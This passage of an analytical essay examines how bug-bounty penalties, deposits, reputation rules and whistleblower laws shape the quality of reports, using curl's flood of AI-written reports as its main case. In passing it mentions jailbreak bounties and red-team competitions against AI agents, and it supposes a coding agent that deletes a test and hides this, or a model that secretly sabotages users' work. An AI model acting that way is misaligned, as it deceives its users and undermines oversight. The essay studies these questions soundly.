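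The company has its own preferred cutoff, p\*. If checking a report costs it $500 and a valid finding is worth $20,000 to it after the bounty, it wants to see anything at least 2.5% likely to be valid. Solving the formula for F gives the penalty that makes reporters agree:

F = (p\*B − c) / (1 − p\*)

That is about $205 if a report costs $50 to write and $255 if it costs $1, so the ideal penalty is well below the $500 in the table.

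The calculation is harder in practice because B includes whatever else a reporter gains, such as public credit or advertising for their company's scanning tool, and p is only what the reporter believes. Someone who trusts a chatbot's invented flaw may think it is 90% likely to be real, and a moderate penalty won't deter them until they have lost a few deposits.

### What happened to curl

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. It began paying bounties in 2019. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* lists awards of roughly $500 for a minor flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a serious one. When Stenberg wrote it, the project had received 477 reports and confirmed 73 of them, about 15%. For a $500 award, the formula gives a cutoff of 10% when a report costs $50 to write and 0.2% when it costs $1.

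*The pressure* and related posts by Stenberg report that the share of reports curl confirmed fell below 5% in 2025. Some reports were pure invention. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. LWN describes the measures Stenberg tried first. A form asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

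Money can't fully explain the flood of reports to curl, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and their report volumes stayed flat or fell slightly. Curl may have been a more attractive target.

The effect of ending the bounty is even harder to interpret. Reports dwindled at first, while curl was also moving its reporting from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub. In March it returned to HackerOne, still without paying, and reports soon arrived at twice the 2025 rate and were much better. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* puts the confirmed share back at 15% to 16%. Stenberg, posting as bagder, said that the tools had changed and that curl had changed nothing, which suggests that ending the bounty did not cause the improvement. The higher volume also shows that people will submit many reports without a reward when writing them takes little effort.

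By October, Stenberg thought invented reports were practically gone, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI (*ignore the slop*, 2026). The new problem was real bugs presented as security flaws. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) sorted them as follows.

| Curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
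| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of these 45 findings, 41 were real bugs, but only five showed that curl was insecure. A red teamer can likewise describe a model's behavior correctly but be wrong to call it deception.

Curl's maintainers had also raised their standard for vulnerabilities. They were receiving so many reports that they decided to dismiss more far-fetched flaws as ordinary bugs, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. The 11% figure is therefore a poor measure of the scanner alone.

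### What other programs did in 2026

In March, Google's bug bounty program for open-source software began requiring stronger proof for certain tiers (CSO Online, 2026). In October, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. Google said the vast majority of automated submissions weren't valid, according to Garland's *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (2026), and promised an update in early 2027. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's awards, also paused its payouts, and Node.js stopped paying as a result, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

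GitHub (2026) kept paying but split its program in two in July.

| Severity | Public program | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher can qualify for the invited tier with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. These criteria count valid findings and ignore invalid ones, so on their own they would reward someone who submits a hundred guesses. A separate rule penalizes guessing by limiting researchers without a good enough record on HackerOne to four initial submissions, which they will use on their four most promising findings.

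Bounties as a whole haven't collapsed. HackerOne's chief executive told Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, though routine findings will be harder to earn money from. HackerOne has an interest in saying its business is healthy, but GitHub's new price list is consistent with this account.

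Demanding proof is probably the best of these measures when proof of a false claim is hard to produce. It did little for curl's later problem, because AI can now produce a working demonstration in a prompt or two. Even when a demonstration shows that a bug exists, the curl team still has to decide whether it matters, which takes hours to days per report.

### Reputation, rate limits and deductions

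The incentive problem is older than AI-written reports. The bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd marked 34.5% of submissions to its public programs invalid between 2013 and mid-2015, and HackerOne, another such platform, once had a rate of 54%. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models the causes of these invalid reports and compares remedies.

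In the model, hackers divide their time between looking for flaws and checking what they have found. They earn a bounty for each valid report and lose nothing for an invalid one. Checking takes time and never earns an extra bounty, so they do best to check nothing, and they submit everything. Laszka and colleagues then compared three rules in a simulation where only a fifth of the discoveries were valid and one of the two kinds of hacker was better at checking.

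| Rule | Best improvement for the organization |
|---|---|
| Accept reports only from hackers with a high enough share of valid ones | 31% |
| Limit the number of reports per hacker | 13% |
| Deduct money for each invalid report | 52% |

A deduction (F in the formula above) did best because each hacker could decide how much checking was worthwhile. A fixed accuracy requirement forces people who are bad at checking to be as accurate as those who are good at it. Setting the rate limit even slightly wrong could also leave the organization worse off than having no rule.

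The 52% figure is somewhat doubtful because the organization keeps the deductions in this model, so part of its gain could be money taken from hackers rather than time saved. Checking a report in the model also always reveals the truth, which is unrealistic for a claim about what an AI intended. If bounties are low, strict rules drive hackers away, and valid reports disappear along with invalid ones.

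Evidence from real platforms is more limited. HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* reports that earlier measures had reduced the share of invalid submissions to 28%, and that 10% of hackers produced half of the remaining invalid submissions. Rules based on a hacker's track record could therefore target a small group. Laszka and colleagues cite a further drop to around 25% after HackerOne introduced accuracy requirements and stricter rate limits. These are the platform's own before-and-after figures, with no comparison group, and they don't show how many valid reports the rules prevented.

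If people can freely open new accounts, the largest penalty a reputation system can impose is the loss of the old account's value. A newcomer's account has no value yet, so a bad record doesn't hurt them.

Higher rewards can also bring in better reports. In July 2024 Google raised its top bounty for the most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that bugs from exceptionally good reports then rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while Google programs with unchanged rewards saw no significant increase. The number of new participants stayed about the same, but a few of them were very productive. Because the study counts confirmed flaws, and most reports never lead to one, it doesn't show whether the larger reward also attracted more bad reports. Its main data end in 2024, before AI-written reports became common.

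### What AI companies pay for

AI companies have mostly offered bounties for failures they can define in advance, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety limits. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its model to answer a set of ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. In February of that year, Anthropic used eight questions in a public test of its safety filters. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid a total of $55,000.

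This definition removes much of the dispute about validity. A participant who gets seven of the eight answers hasn't met the standard, whatever they think of the model's safety. The definition also excludes almost everything this reference covers. Nobody could win these prizes by showing that an agent deleted a test and hid the deletion from its user, because a judge would first have to decide what the agent knew.

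Competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, come closer to misbehavior by agents. In its 2025 challenge with the UK AI Security Institute, participants tried to make 22 AI models break specific rules in realistic tasks. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. That success rate would be terrible for reports to curl, but it does little harm in a competition, where software can screen the attempts and rejecting a failed one costs the organizers a fraction of a cent. Organizers have no reason to charge a deposit when false alarms cost so little. But because the participants were trying to cause violations, their success rate doesn't measure how often agents misbehave on their own.

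The company that pays the bounty normally decides whether a finding is valid. Wang and colleagues explain that Google's own reviewers make the final decision on rewards. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says that a separate AI program, launched that year, gave researchers more clarity about scope and reward amounts. Clear rules help a reporter estimate the chance that a finding will be accepted, but the company still has a conflict of interest, because rejecting a finding lets it avoid paying the bounty and admitting a failure.

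Appeals are weak by comparison. Platforms such as HackerOne act as a contact point when hackers and companies disagree (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), but this falls short of an independent ruling. OpenAI's biological bounty also bound participants to confidentiality. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but confidentiality means that participants whose findings are rejected can't ask the public for a second opinion.

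Since October 26, curl has handled all but serious security flaws in public, and the team can reassess a verdict if someone objects with a convincing argument (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). Stenberg considered dismissing all minor flaws, but CVE, the international catalog of vulnerabilities, has an appeals process, and somebody else would list a real flaw that curl refused to list (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). This limits how high curl can set its threshold for listing a flaw. There doesn't seem to be a comparable body for disputed claims that an AI model misbehaved.

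### How other systems treat accusers

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to stop processing notices of illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning, from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. The platform must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of everything the person submitted, the gravity of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intent.

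In the formula, F is zero for an honest mistake on a difficult question and rises only for someone who repeatedly sends obvious nonsense. This protects occasional reporters well, but it would do less about curl's 36 ordinary bugs, none of which were manifestly unfounded.

The Act also lets organizations become "trusted flaggers", whose notices platforms must process first. National regulators can revoke an organization's status if too many of its notices are inaccurate. Accusers with more influence therefore have more to lose, which seems a sensible arrangement for AI evaluators too.

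ERROR, a project at the University of Bern, pays people to check published scientific papers (Malte Elson, *Nature*, 2024). Reviewers get up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, whether or not they find errors, and a bonus for any errors they find, up to 2,500 francs for the most serious. If a paper had a 10% chance of containing a serious error, the bonus alone would average 250 francs for what may be days of work, and many reviewers would decline or hunt for something to call an error.

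ERROR also pays authors for taking part, and pays them more if reviewers find no errors or only minor ones, which gives them a reason to cooperate. But authors must agree to the review first, and those who suspect their own work is faulty are probably less likely to. An AI developer that could choose which of its models outsiders examined could similarly hold back the ones it suspected of misbehaving.

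Whistleblower rewards are much larger because the reporter risks more. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects when a tip leads to penalties above $1 million. Suppose an employee expects a $2 million reward if the tip proves correct, and expects retaliation to reduce future earnings by $500,000 whether or not it does. Here c is the $500,000 loss, and the employee expects to gain from reporting only if the tip's chance of proving correct is above a cutoff of 25%. If every failed tip also led to a $1 million fine, the cutoff would be 50%. If the fine applied only to people who knowingly lied, and courts could recognize them, an honest employee's cutoff would stay at 25%.

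Whether whistleblower rewards work depends on whether courts can tell a liar from someone who was honestly wrong. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021) model this problem in *Whistleblower rewards, false reports, and corporate fraud*. They conclude that severe retaliation calls for larger rewards, which in turn require tougher sanctions against fraudulent reports, and that a reward program shouldn't exist unless courts are accurate enough. They also note that false reports haven't been a major problem in several American programs.

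The rewards do seem to bring out information. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied fraud at large American companies and found that employees exposed 41% of cases in health care, against 14% in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care are often eligible for a reward because the fraud is often against the government. Health care differs from other industries in many other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

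The argument about accurate courts implies that rewards suit some accusations about AI better than others. A court can establish whether a company concealed a failed safety test, but it would struggle to establish whether a model meant to deceive anyone. A large reward for accusing a model of deception, backed by a large fine, would make reporting a gamble for honest and dishonest reporters alike.

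### "Reasonable cause to believe"

Whistleblower laws also set a threshold for accusing, but in words rather than as a probability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The belief only has to be reasonable given what the employee knew, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected. This avoids the mistake of the audit supervisors who marked down justified investigations for finding nothing.

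SB 53 requires only fairly modest evidence of a catastrophic risk, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee's proof that a coding agent lied about a deleted test wouldn't meet that threshold. The employee would have to show that the company broke the act, or rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reasonable reports of any legal violation.

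SB 53 also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes independent red teamers and bounty hunters. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect contractors. Existing federal whistleblower laws cover particular subjects, such as securities fraud, and apply to AI only when a case involves one of those subjects.

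European protection is broader. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors as well as employees, and requires reporters to have had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true when they reported it. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act from August 2026. Member states must penalize people who knowingly report false information, but reporters who make an honest error keep their protection.

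All these laws reduce what employees lose to retaliation, at least on paper. But an employee who expects to win a lawsuit three years after losing their job will still count most of that loss when deciding whether to report.

### The true reports a penalty prevents

Any penalty large enough to stop careless reports will also stop some correct ones. Suppose outsiders have 10,000 suspicions about a company's model that are each 1% likely to be valid, and 200 that are each 10% likely. If a valid report earns $10,000, each report costs $50 to write, and there is no penalty for invalid reports, outsiders will submit all 10,200, and about 120 will be valid. If they also lose a $500 deposit for each invalid report, they will submit only those that are more than about 5.2% likely to be valid. The company then receives only the 200 stronger reports, about 20 of them valid.

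The company has lost 100 real findings. If checking a report costs $500, it has also saved $5 million in checking and $1 million in bounties. The deposit was a good idea only if those findings were worth less than $60,000 each on average. That may well be true of minor bugs, but is unlikely for a finding that a model secretly sabotages its users' work.

A deposit can exclude careful reporters, because someone who doesn't have $500 to spare can't submit even a finding they are sure about. Stenberg rejected an entry fee for curl partly because it would exclude some people with legitimate reports and partly because refunds and international payments would create more work.

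Standing matters as well as money. Reviewers may take a well-known researcher's report seriously and dismiss the same report from a stranger. If a is the chance that the company accepts a valid report, the reporter should submit when

p > (F + c) / [a × (B + F)]

With the $500 deposit, the cutoff is 5.8% for a researcher whose valid reports succeed 90% of the time and 10.5% for a stranger whose valid reports succeed half the time. The researcher would therefore report a 10% suspicion, but the stranger would not. Without a deposit, both would report it, since their cutoffs would be 0.6% and 1%.

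A limited number of free submissions seems fairer than a cash deposit, because everyone gets the same allowance regardless of what they can afford. But four submissions is rather few if newcomers' valid reports are often rejected, and a program could restore a submission when a good-faith report narrowly falls short. It could also ask reporters to estimate how likely their finding is to be valid and score those estimates, as with the reviewers in the previous section. A newcomer could then report a suspicion they think is 3% likely to be valid, without having to call it critical to get anyone to read it.
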